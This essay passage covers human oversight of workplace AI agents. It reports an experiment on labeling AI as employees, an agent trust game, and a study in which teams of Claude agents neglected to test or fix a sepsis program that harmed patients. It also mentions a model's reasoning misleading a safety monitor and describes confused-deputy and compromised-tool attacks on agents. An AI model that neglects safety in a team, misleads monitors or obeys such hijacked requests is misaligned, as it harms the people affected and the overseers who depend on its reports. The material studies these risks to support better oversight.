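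Auditors offer another comparison, because they check the work of people they get to know. Johnson, Khurana and Reynolds (2002), in *Audit-Firm Tenure and the Quality of Financial Reports*, found that companies' accounts were of lower quality in the second and third years with an audit firm than in years four to eight. They found no decline in quality at nine years or more. New auditors may miss things because they don't yet understand the business.

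Carey and Simnett (2006), in *Audit Partner Tenure and Audit Quality*, studied the individual partners in charge of audits in Australia. Partners who had worked with a client for more than seven years were less likely to warn that a struggling company might not survive. Familiarity may therefore make a checker better informed but also more lenient. But clients pay their auditors, so the leniency may not come from trust.

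### Why people stop checking reliable machines

People also tend to check a machine less when they rarely have a reason to. Researchers call this over-reliance on automation, or complacency. In an experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), people did two flying tasks in a simulator while an automated system dealt with engine faults, and they had to catch any faults it missed. They caught about a third of these when the system's reliability stayed constant, but about 82% when it kept changing. People with no other task caught nearly all of them, so divided attention was part of the problem.

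An engineer with her own work to finish is in a similar position when an agent asks her to approve a change. Later studies have found that people check AI output less carefully when a task is complex or time is short, which is also when mistakes are most likely.

Skipping a check can still be a sensible decision. Suppose a check takes a manager one hour and catches half of all mistakes, and a missed mistake takes the firm 40 hours to repair. If she thinks there is a 10% chance of a mistake, checking saves 0.1 × 0.5 × 40 = 2 hours on average, which is more than the hour it takes.

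She might stop checking because the agent has a good record and she now puts the chance of a mistake at only 4%. A check would then save 0.8 hours on average, less than the hour it takes. But she might also stop while still believing the chance is 10%, if she feels answerable for only 40% of the damage, because the saving that matters to her is again 0.8 hours. She signs off without looking in both cases, but only the first involves greater trust in the agent. Skipping the check also benefits the firm if her 4% estimate is right. If she has merely stopped feeling responsible, the firm loses an average of two hours for each hour she saves.

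*Delegation and Verification under AI* makes a related argument with a mathematical model of a rational worker whose interests differ from the employer's. Such a worker can delegate too much and check too little without any psychological bias, even as AI makes the basic task more likely to succeed. Very small differences in workers' ability to check may lead to sharply different behavior.

### Identical documents from a tool, an AI employee and a person

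Wiles and colleagues tested whether calling an AI an employee changes how managers check its work. Of the 1,261 managers they surveyed, 857 returned for the experiment about a week later, and 813 of those passed an attention check. Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing deliberate errors. Human-resources managers read job descriptions and finance managers read budget documents.

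Managers in the same field received the same documents but were told different things about where they came from. Some were told that they had used an AI tool to write the drafts, others that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them, and the rest that the drafts came from a human employee called Alex.

The researchers measured accuracy with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. It combines R, the share of errors that a manager caught, with P, the share of the manager's flags that marked real errors:

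F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

They also asked managers whether they wanted someone else to review the documents. Almost everyone did when there was no penalty for saying yes, so a second version of the question put reward tickets at stake. Managers who asked for another review gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors, and lost three if they had caught more. Finally, managers divided 100 points of responsibility for the documents among themselves, their team, their organization's leadership and the AI system.

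Across all the managers, the AI-employee label had no significant effect on any of the main outcomes. Compared with the tool label, it changed the F1 score by an average of −0.003, with a 95% range from about −0.04 to +0.03. A large general effect on accuracy is therefore unlikely.

The label did make a difference among the 23% of surveyed managers whose firms list AI agents on organizational or workflow charts. Each cell below gives the result under the tool label, followed by the change under the AI-employee label.

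| Outcome | Firms without agents on charts | Firms with agents on charts |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (F1) | 0.49 (+0.02) | 0.44 (−0.07) |
| Share of errors caught | 42% (+2 points) | 37% (−7 points) |
| Asked for further review with tickets at stake | 45% (−3 points) | 50% (+22 points) |
| Responsibility given to self | 62% (+1 point) | 51% (−9 points) |
| Responsibility given to the AI | 12% (+2 points) | 19% (+8 points) |

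In firms that list agents on their org charts, accuracy fell by about 16% and requests for further review rose by 44%, both in relative terms. Labeling the work as a human employee's caused no comparable loss of accuracy, so managers were not simply relaxing because a subordinate had done the work.

Managers were often right to ask for another review. Most caught fewer than half of the errors, so they stood to gain tickets by asking. In firms that put agents on their organizational charts, the AI-employee label made managers' requests for review better match their actual performance.

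The additional reviews could make up for the weaker checking. Suppose a second reviewer catches 37% of the errors the manager misses. Under the tool label, the manager catches 37% of errors and asks for a second review half the time, so together they catch about 49%. Under the AI-employee label, the manager catches only 30% but asks for a second review 72% of the time, so the total is again about 49%, though the extra reviews take more of other people's time. If the second reviewer is also less careful with an AI employee's work and catches only 30% of the remaining errors, the total falls to 45%.

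### How much weight the result can bear

The result for firms that list agents on their organizational charts is based on few people. If the survey share held among the 813 managers in the analysis, about 187 came from such firms, or roughly 60 for each label. A rise of 22 percentage points in requests for further review would be about 14 people. The accuracy results are based on even fewer people, because only 713 managers submitted their reviewed documents.

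The paper's figures show 90% intervals, which make effects look more certain than the usual 95% intervals would. Its regression tables allow a stricter test of whether the label's effect differed between firms with and without agents on charts. The 95% interval for that difference is about 1 to 16 points for accuracy and 8 to 42 points for further review, the firmest of the findings. For managers' own responsibility, the interval runs from a 20-point drop to a very slight rise, so chance could explain the difference.

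Wiles and colleagues also compared about two dozen outcomes according to whether the firm had agents on its organization chart. Across that many outcomes, some differences that large would probably appear by chance, so it matters whether the researchers planned this comparison in advance. They registered their main outcomes before the experiment, but the public part of the registration, Bedard's (2026) *AI Framing and Review Behavior*, doesn't mention organization charts, and the full analysis plan isn't public.

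The descriptions differed in more than the label. Managers in the tool group read that they had recently started using the tool, while ALEX-3 had been on the manager's team for six months and appeared on the department's chart. A manager might reasonably check a new tool more carefully than a colleague of six months, whatever the label. But the human Alex had also been there for six months, and managers checked Alex's work about as carefully as the tool's.

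The researchers also did not decide which firms put agents on their organizational charts. Those firms tended to be larger and more enthusiastic about AI, and their managers in the study were less senior. Wiles and colleagues found that company size, being in the technology industry and daily use of AI did not produce the same pattern, which makes these explanations less likely. But firms that list agents may differ in other ways, such as how clearly they assign responsibility.

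Several accounts of the experiment leave out the distinction between firms. Three of the experiment's four researchers helped write Kropp, Bedard and colleagues' (2026) *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, and Boston Consulting Group's summary of that article reports that managers identified 18% fewer errors. O’Donnell's (2026) *AI agents are not your “coworkers”* gives the same figure for people in general, and Rogelberg's (2026) *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* also presents the effect as general.

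The 18% probably refers to the share of errors caught at companies with AI agents on their organizational charts, which fell 7.1 points from 37%, a relative drop of about 19%. Across all managers, the share fell by less than half a point. The Star's *We're only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026) more accurately reports that the source of the documents made little difference except at companies with agents on their charts.

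The March 2026 version of the paper is marked preliminary. It dates the experiment to January 2025, almost certainly by mistake, because the registration schedules the experiment for 9 to 16 January 2026 and records ethics approval in December 2025. A later version came out in July with a new subtitle, *Evidence on Delegation and Oversight*, according to HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*. The later version still reports a drop of about 16%, but only among managers whose organizations list agents on charts.

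### Responsibility without greater trust

The label did not raise managers' confidence in signing off on the AI's documents, and managers in firms that list agents on their organizational charts asked for further review more often. If the label had made managers trust the AI more, they should have been more confident and asked for less review. The label also made no clear difference to how much decision-making authority they thought an AI should have.

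This pattern fits a loss of responsibility better. These managers resemble the one in the earlier example who still thinks there is a 10% chance of a mistake but feels answerable for less of the damage. Wiles gave HCAMag a similar explanation, saying that managers don't necessarily think the work is good but feel that "it's already not my job". People who draft an email with a chatbot usually read it before sending it, because their name is at the bottom.

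In a New York Times article republished by The Star, Wiles explains that people who manage humans usually feel answerable for their team's errors and so check the work closely. In the experiment, managers who thought a person had drafted the documents assigned about 12 more points of responsibility to their team than managers in the tool group did. But they kept most of the responsibility themselves, and their accuracy did not suffer.

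Interviews suggest that people can blame an AI employee for mistakes even though it faces no consequences. One manager told Wiles and colleagues that the firm would not give the AI a poor performance review or withhold its bonus, but that a mistake was still "on the technology" and not on the person. In Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, another manager says that when something goes wrong, people ask why Kevin, an AI agent, made a mistake. Sceptics would point out that blaming Kevin puts no pressure on anyone to do better, because Kevin has nothing to lose.

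Responsibility is only the more likely explanation. The evidence that managers gave up responsibility is weaker than the evidence that they asked for more reviews, and the paper doesn't show that those who gave up the most responsibility also missed the most errors. Trust may also have contributed indirectly. According to HCAMag, managers tend to assume that their organization wouldn't assign them a bad AI employee. That would be trust in the employer, much as the conferred-trust view predicts, but it doesn't explain why the same managers wanted someone else to check the work.

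The difference matters because a manager who has stopped checking because they trust the agent too much needs better information about how often it fails. That information would be little help to a manager who already expects mistakes but thinks they are someone else's problem. It may also be little help to the colleagues who assumed Team Agent was dealing with a problem in the group chat.

### When less checking is worthwhile

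Defenders of trust can reply that one purpose of trust is to reduce checking. A manager who rereads every line of an agent's work gets little benefit from delegating it, and her colleagues may have to wait for her to finish.

An experiment with AI agents shows how constant checking can itself become dangerous. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) had language models play a survival game in groups of four. To escape a room, the group needs a password made of the answers to four arithmetic puzzles, and each agent starts with only one of them. In each round, an agent can pass, pay a coin to check another agent's puzzle, or volunteer a password. A correct password frees everyone still alive, while a wrong one kills the agent that offered it. If nobody volunteers, the game eliminates one agent at random.

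Three of the agents used the model that Chen was testing, and a script determined whether the fourth was right or wrong. Chen counted how often each model checked other agents' puzzles with and without memory of earlier games. Chen used the drop in checking when models had memory as the measure of trust, because an agent that skips a check saves a coin but risks its life on another agent's answer. This measures only behaviour, not whether the models feel trust.

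When the scripted partner was always right, four of the six models reduced their checks by roughly 60–85%. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 went from 2.8 checks a game to 0.4. Google's smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash went only from 6.2 to 5.7.

Chen also ran games in which the partner failed between one and three times. About 84% of the GPT-5.1 agents survived these, compared with 44% of the Gemini 2.5 Flash agents. The survival figures and causes of death together show what each model gained and lost:

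| Outcome for the agents | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Survived | 84% | 44% |
| Died because nobody volunteered | 11% | 56% |
| Died after offering a wrong password | 5% | 1% |

GPT-5.1's trust led to more deaths from wrong passwords but prevented many more from indecision. Gemini 2.5 Flash rarely died from a wrong password because it seldom offered any password.

This doesn't prove that Flash would have survived by checking less, since it may also have been worse at deciding when it had enough information. The game penalizes delay severely, and with a smaller penalty, more checking might have helped. A manager reviewing next year's budget can usually wait a day without serious harm, although an engineer fixing a payment service during an outage may have less time. Chen used simple arithmetic and gave each model only five runs with a reliable partner and ten for each pattern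 of failures.

The models that learned to trust could also become suspicious again. In one set of games, the partner was right three times and then failed twice. Claude Opus 4.6 made an average of 2.5 checks in the games where this partner was right, compared with 1.3 when the partner never failed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57% of its checks at the unreliable partner after two failures in a row at the start, compared with 24% when the two failures were further apart. Some models checked everyone more after a failure, including teammates that had made no mistakes.

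Chen's agents reduced their checking because of a partner's record, which is easier to defend than the managers' reduced checking in Wiles and colleagues' experiment. Those managers had never seen ALEX-3's earlier work. They had read only that it had been on the team for six months and had a place on the chart, and they couldn't tell from either fact how many errors to expect.

The agents also found out quickly when their trust was misplaced, because anyone who gave a wrong password died. A manager who approves a flawed budget may not discover the error until the money runs out, and nobody may ever realize that good candidates didn't apply because a job description listed the wrong requirements.

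## How to oversee agents that hold social roles at work

An agent that takes part in several team chats affects who talks to whom and what people hear. A manager can't check this influence by rereading a single document, as they could with a budget the agent drafted.

### What permissions miss

An agent's permissions determine which files it can open and what it can do with them, but they don't show who depends on it for news or what people have told it.

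Burt uses the term "structural hole" for a gap between two groups that seldom talk. A broker has ties to both groups, so they hear each group's news early and can choose what to pass on. An agent could become a broker without any new permissions by summarizing one team's work for another, introducing people, and answering questions for many groups.

Burt's measure of "constraint" shows how much someone's contacts overlap. For an agent a, it is

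C = Σⱼ [p(a, j) + Σₖ p(a, k) p(k, j)]²

Here p(a, j) is the share of the agent's contact that is with team j, and the inner sum adds the routes that reach j through another team k. A lower C means the agent has more opportunity to act as a broker. Suppose an agent divides its time equally among four teams. If those teams never talk to each other, C is 4 × (1/4)², or 0.25. If each team instead divides its time equally among the other three teams and the agent, C rises to 4 × (1/4 + 3/16)², or about 0.77. The agent could have the same permissions in both cases.

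Team Agent did some of a broker's work. Qadri and colleagues report that people relied on it to connect related projects and to manage information within and between teams. It could tell people what they had missed in a chat, brief them before a meeting and change the priority of bugs. Sometimes it proposed meetings nobody wanted, which left colleagues in the awkward position of turning each other down. The interviews don't show how much influence it gained this way, so any claim about its influence is an inference.

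An agent may also shape what its overseers learn. A manager who reads only an agent's weekly summary can't see what the summary left out, and the agent can't report a mistake it never noticed. No workplace study has measured this, but in the security incidents described earlier, a model's reasoning misled Anthropic's monitor in a similar way.

People may also tell an agent things they would not tell everyone. One of Team Agent's users wanted an agent that could follow a private chat among team leaders and use discretion about what to repeat elsewhere. Such an agent would know more about some employees' prospects than the employees themselves. It could learn this just by being in the chat, without anyone deciding to confide in it.

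An agent can be hard to remove once people or other software depend on it. One user called Team Agent a "lifesaver". The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cybersecurity agencies from five countries wrote together, describes a hypothetical procurement agent whose outputs other agents gradually come to trust.

Suppose removing an agent costs a firm $5,000 while staff still know how to do its job, but $50,000 once they have forgotten. A manager who weighs the agent's expected harm against the cost of removal would then tolerate ten times as much harm before removing it. Attachment could make removal even harder. The team that gave Team Agent a name also credited it with a "soul". Nobody has studied whether such teams resist giving an agent up.

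People also disagree about what control of an agent means. *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) compared two online communities. In one, where people discussed running their own agents, control mostly meant permissions, limits and ways to undo mistakes. In the other, about a social network for agents, Shi and DiFranzo found more concern with whether agents were legitimate and who answered for what they wrote. Their data cover about a week, and one analyst sorted the topics into themes. When they analysed both communities together, 79% of threads in the second fell under reliability, so their reading of that community is open to question. Still, a firm could set an agent's permissions correctly and leave staff asking who had allowed it to speak for them.

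### What a safety lead changed in teams of AI agents

If everyone on a team can correct an agent, each person may leave it to someone else. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in teams made up only of AI agents. The researchers gave the same job either to one Claude agent or to a team of nine, in which a project manager divided the work among eight coders.

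In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost within $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, but the budget covered treatment for only 14. Staying within budget therefore meant missing at least half of the cases, so the agents had to decide which goal mattered more.

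Teams usually gave safety less weight than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A firm therefore can't predict how a team of agents will behave from the behavior of a single agent or from the team's behavior on a different task.

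Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole program on real data, and when they found that it would harm patients, they were less likely to try to fix it. Across all the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but 4 points higher after the researchers adjusted for whether anyone had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it.

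In that analysis, the model that labelled the agents' behaviour knew how each program had performed, which could have influenced its labels, although it had to support them with quotations. The same behaviours explained less of the gap in the news task.

In the most reliable remedy, the project manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system and made one coder the safety lead, with the power to change any file. This combination raised the sepsis score by 32 points over an ordinary team. A safety lead alone raised it by 26 points on average, but worked unevenly on two of the five models. Neither telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety nor having them review each other's work reliably closed the gap.

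This result supports giving one person clear authority over an agent rather than asking a whole team to monitor it. One of Team Agent's users described a "bystander effect", which suggests that mixed teams have a similar problem. But the experiment used only Claude models and included no people. Its safety lead was an agent that could read the whole project quickly and had no other work to protect. A human lead might be too busy to look, or reluctant to overrule a popular agent, and colleagues might check less because someone else was in charge.

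### A named person for each agent

Each agent should have one named person who answers for what it does. The Australian government's *Agentic AI addendum*, part of its technical standard for public agencies, calls for human accountability and for records that trace outcomes back to an agent's actions. The records matter because agents can make it hard to tell what caused an action, as ASIS International's *Agentic AI safety guidance* notes in its summary of advice from six agencies.

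Naming a person to oversee an agent makes it harder for everyone to assume that someone else is watching. That person needs the authority to pause the agent and enough time to follow its work. If they have neither, naming them mostly just determines who gets blamed when the agent fails. They may also take the blame for faults in the maker's model that they could not have found. Because the agent's failures reflect on them, they may be slow to report any, so someone else should also review the agent.

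### Permissions, steps and model changes

An agent's permissions should depend on tests of the work it will do, not on how many teams like it. Under this rule, the fraud team in the earlier example would have tested the agent on fraud rules before letting it change them, whatever Nadia had said. Good tests take time to prepare, and they are least informative about tasks that depend on discretion.

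Who makes a request also matters. The six agencies describe an insider who asks an update agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs" at the same time. The insider has no right to delete the logs, but the agent does, so it deletes them. Security specialists call this a "confused deputy". Claude Tag's permissions are the same for everyone in a channel, so a firm using it would need to limit the agent to what the channel's least authorized member may do.

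Permissions can widen in steps as the agent's record grows. The Australian Signals Directorate advises organizations to deploy agents incrementally and keep them to low-risk tasks. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* reports advice to increase autonomy only as confidence and assurance measures mature. Because a new model can make the old record misleading, the agent should go back one step in permissions after each model change until it passes the tests again. The firm loses time to this whenever the maker releases an update. Makers don't announce every change, so the firm should also repeat the tests on fixed dates.

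### Reviewers and records

Like the auditors described earlier, reviewers who work with an agent every day may become lenient. Reviewers from other teams know less about the work, but they have less reason to go easy on the agent or its sponsor.

A firm could use both an insider and an outsider as reviewers. If the insider catches 60% of mistakes and the outsider independently catches 40%, together they catch 76% (1 − 0.4 × 0.6). If the outsider catches only mistakes that the insider also catches, the second review adds nothing. Rotating outsiders would help keep them from becoming attached too, though each new one would have to learn the job.

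Reviewers also need records that the agent doesn't write or select, such as original messages and the payment system's own log. These records can still be misleading. In the six agencies' procurement example, an attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action. Logs should therefore record who or what prompted each action. Fuller logs expose more of what colleagues told the agent, so the firm has to restrict who can read them while still having someone review them.

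### Marking and undoing an agent's actions

When Team Agent made a chain of mistaken edits in a shared document, people could not easily separate its changes from everyone else's and undo them. Qadri and colleagues recommend a clean way to reverse an agent's actions, in addition to the visible markers mentioned earlier.

Both require changes to software designed for human users. People may also stop noticing a marker that appears on half the messages in a channel. Some actions can't be undone. A colleague can restore a deleted paragraph but can't make people forget a secret, and a bank may not be able to recover a payment. People need to step in before an agent takes actions like these. Cybersecurity Dive quotes the six agencies' advice to require human approval "where the cost of error is high".

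### Consent and spaces without agents

Some of Team Agent's users set up private chats without it. An employer could provide such spaces openly, so that people could discuss a colleague's health or complain about the agent without wondering who else might see what they said. These spaces would also limit the agent's influence as a broker. If the four teams in the earlier calculation met regularly without the agent, they would depend less on it to learn about each other.

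The agent would miss decisions made in a private chat that excludes it and might act on old information. Colleagues left out of the chat would miss those decisions too. A rule also can't stop someone from repeating to the agent what they heard in private.

Consent gives a team some say over what the agent joins. Every member of Team Agent's teams signed an agreement before the agent arrived, yet one participant could not recall anyone agreeing to its private messages. A team should therefore decide again when an agent gains a new role. Asking everyone slows adoption, and one refusal could block an agent that the rest of the team wants. Employees may also agree because their manager is keen on the agent. The team can't consent for suppliers or other departments whose messages the agent will read.

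### Practising removal

The *Agentic AI addendum* also calls for ways to stop an agent quickly, restore the last safe state and retire the agent securely. Being able to stop an agent is of little use if people are afraid to do it because work would halt. A firm can test whether work would continue by switching the agent off for a day and having people do its job.

The one-day drill without the agent is inconvenient and probably causes some delays, but it keeps people in practice and shows which tasks nobody remembers how to do. One manager told Qadri and colleagues that people need to keep some responsibilities to improve and advance in their careers, which is another reason not to let an agent do all of a job. A one-day drill won't show how people would cope for a month, or whether they would miss the agent enough to ask for it back.

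### What current rules require

The European Union's AI Act is the most detailed law on human oversight of AI, but its oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which will not include most agents of this kind. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists tools for recruitment and managing workers as high-risk. An agent that ranked job applicants or assessed staff would probably count, but one that summarized chats or processed invoices probably would not.

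The human-oversight rule in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can understand their limits, monitor them, override them and stop them. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. This requirement addresses misplaced trust but not a lost sense of responsibility.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires employers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Employers must also keep any system logs they control for at least six months. Before using the system at work, they must tell affected workers and their representatives, which is less than asking for their consent.

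None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for high-risk uses such as managing workers and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The EU postponed the rules this year, partly because the technical standards were late. By October, standards bodies had published only one of those standards, on quality management.

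Some other parts of the Act already apply. Since August 2026, makers have had to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. Employers must label deepfakes and some AI-generated publications on matters of public interest, according to DLA Piper's *Deployer obligations under the AI Act*. Neither rule requires employers to mark an agent's edits in an internal document. The Act also bans emotion recognition at work, but only when it relies on biometric data such as faces and voices. The ban would probably not cover an agent that judged a colleague's mood from written messages, as Team Agent did, but it might cover one that used voices in a meeting.

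Official guidance goes further than the law in some respects but isn't binding on most employers. The six agencies advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive work and never to give them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. They also warn that an attacker who steals an agent's credentials can act under its name, so agents should not share keys.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on how organizations should identify agents and decide what they may do. In February, it published a draft proposal, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). If the project goes ahead, it should lead to a practical guide based on commercially available products, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. In October, NIST added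 a blog post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). Better identity systems would help a firm establish which agent acted and with whose authority, but they would not show how much colleagues rely on that agent's account of events.

### Where the four views agree and conflict

All four views support naming a person responsible for each agent, keeping independent records, having ways to undo the agent's actions and practising its removal, though for different reasons. Sceptics want a person to answer for an agent because it has nothing of its own to lose. People who expect agents to earn trust need reliable records to judge them by. Those who think trust is conferred need to know which teams tested an agent and which copied another team's decision to trust it. People worried about manufactured trust want evidence that a charming agent can't influence.

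People who think agents should earn trust and people who worry about manipulation disagree more about keeping some spaces free of agents. The first group would eventually let an agent into some private conversations so that it can prove its discretion. The second would worry that the agent could use what it learns there to manipulate people. Rotating reviewers involves a similar conflict, because it helps them stay detached from the agent but gives them less experience with it.

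The sharpest conflict is over whether employers should present agents as colleagues. Sceptics object that calling an agent a colleague implies goodwill it doesn't have. On the earned-trust view, an agent might deserve the title after a good record, but not on its first day. An employer who believes that trust is conferred may want to use the title to speed up adoption. Those who worry about manufactured trust object to this because even an unreliable agent can have a name and a friendly manner.

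Qadri and colleagues think both "tool" and "teammate" are misleading. A tool does what one person tells it to, but Team Agent took the initiative and dealt with many people at once. "Teammate" implies that the agent has obligations and a reputation to protect. The researchers propose treating agents as a new kind of "non-human organizational actor" with its own rules. One participant suggested a code of conduct for agents.

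For now, the evidence supports presenting agents plainly. In the study by Hoffmann and colleagues, calling an AI a teammate made no clear difference to how people saw it. In firms that list agents on their organization charts, the AI-employee label was associated with weaker checking. The benefits of social labels are therefore uncertain, and there is some sign of a drawback. A directory entry could give the agent's function, mark it as AI and name the person responsible for it. Some people would miss a more social manner, and a team could still choose a friendlier tone in its own chat, as long as the agent's permissions didn't depend on how much people liked it.

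### An agent that handles invoices

A hypothetical firm buys an agent to process the 1,000 invoices it receives each month. Ruth, who runs the accounts office, is responsible for the agent, and the staff directory lists it as "Invoice agent (AI), contact Ruth". She asks the purchasing and warehouse teams whether they will accept the agent, since it will read their messages. The warehouse team agrees on condition that the agent stays out of the shift workers' chat.

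In the first week, the agent compares each invoice with the order and the delivery record and drafts a payment. A clerk checks all 250 drafts. Ruth also tests the agent on 2,000 of last year's invoices, and it makes no mistakes. By the rule of three, this rules out a failure rate above about 0.15%. But only 30 of those invoices involved a change to a supplier's bank details, so the agent could still get as many as one in ten such invoices wrong.

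In the second month, Ruth lets the agent pay invoices under $1,000 that match an order and go to an account the firm has paid before. The payment system enforces these limits, so the agent can't get past them by persuasion. A strict reading of the six agencies' advice would limit the agent to drafts, because payments are sensitive. Ruth accepts the risk because each payment is small and she has capped the daily total.

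By the fourth month, the agent's role has grown, though its permissions haven't changed. The warehouse and purchasing teams used to phone each other. Now the warehouse asks the agent what purchasing has ordered, and purchasing asks it what has arrived. A supplier has told the agent about its money troubles, and a supervisor has told it that a colleague's illness caused a delay. Ruth restarts a fortnightly call between the teams and deletes the note about the illness. The finance director now gets monthly figures directly from the payment system instead of from the agent's summary.

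Each month, someone from payroll checks 50 invoices chosen at random. If five of the month's 1,000 invoices contain a serious error, the sample has only about a 23% chance of including any of them. The sample is useful for estimating how often ordinary mistakes occur, but it is too small to reliably catch rare fraud.

She therefore has a clerk phone the supplier about every change of bank details, using the number in the original contract. At about 20 changes a month and ten minutes each, the calls take a little over three hours. If one change in 500 is fraudulent and would cost the firm $40,000, the calls save an average of $1,600 a month. In the sixth month, a criminal who has broken into a supplier's email account sends the agent new bank details, along with a friendly reference to an earlier conversation. The agent accepts the message and drafts the change, but the clerk's call exposes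 the fraud.

In the eighth month, the agent's maker replaces the model. The agent goes back to drafting while Ruth repeats the tests, adding more cases in which bank details change. The new model handles these well but treats some credit notes, which reduce what the firm owes, as bills to pay. Ruth lets the agent pay ordinary invoices again and has a person handle credit notes.

A month later, Ruth switches the agent off for a day. Two clerks get through 40 of the day's 50 invoices, so a month without the agent would leave a backlog of about 200. Neither clerk remembers how to handle foreign sales tax. Ruth writes down the procedure, arranges for a third person to learn the work and repeats the drill every quarter.

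After 14 months, the firm changes its accounting software and retires the agent. An administrator cancels its account and keys, then looks for other agents and automatic jobs that relied on it. The administrator finds a purchasing agent that treated every invoice the retired agent had approved as proof of delivery. Ruth assigns the open queries to named people, tells suppliers whom to write to, and keeps the payment logs but not what people told the agent in confidence. Several colleagues say they will miss the old agent and ask her to give its replacement the same powers, but she lets the replacement only write drafts at first.
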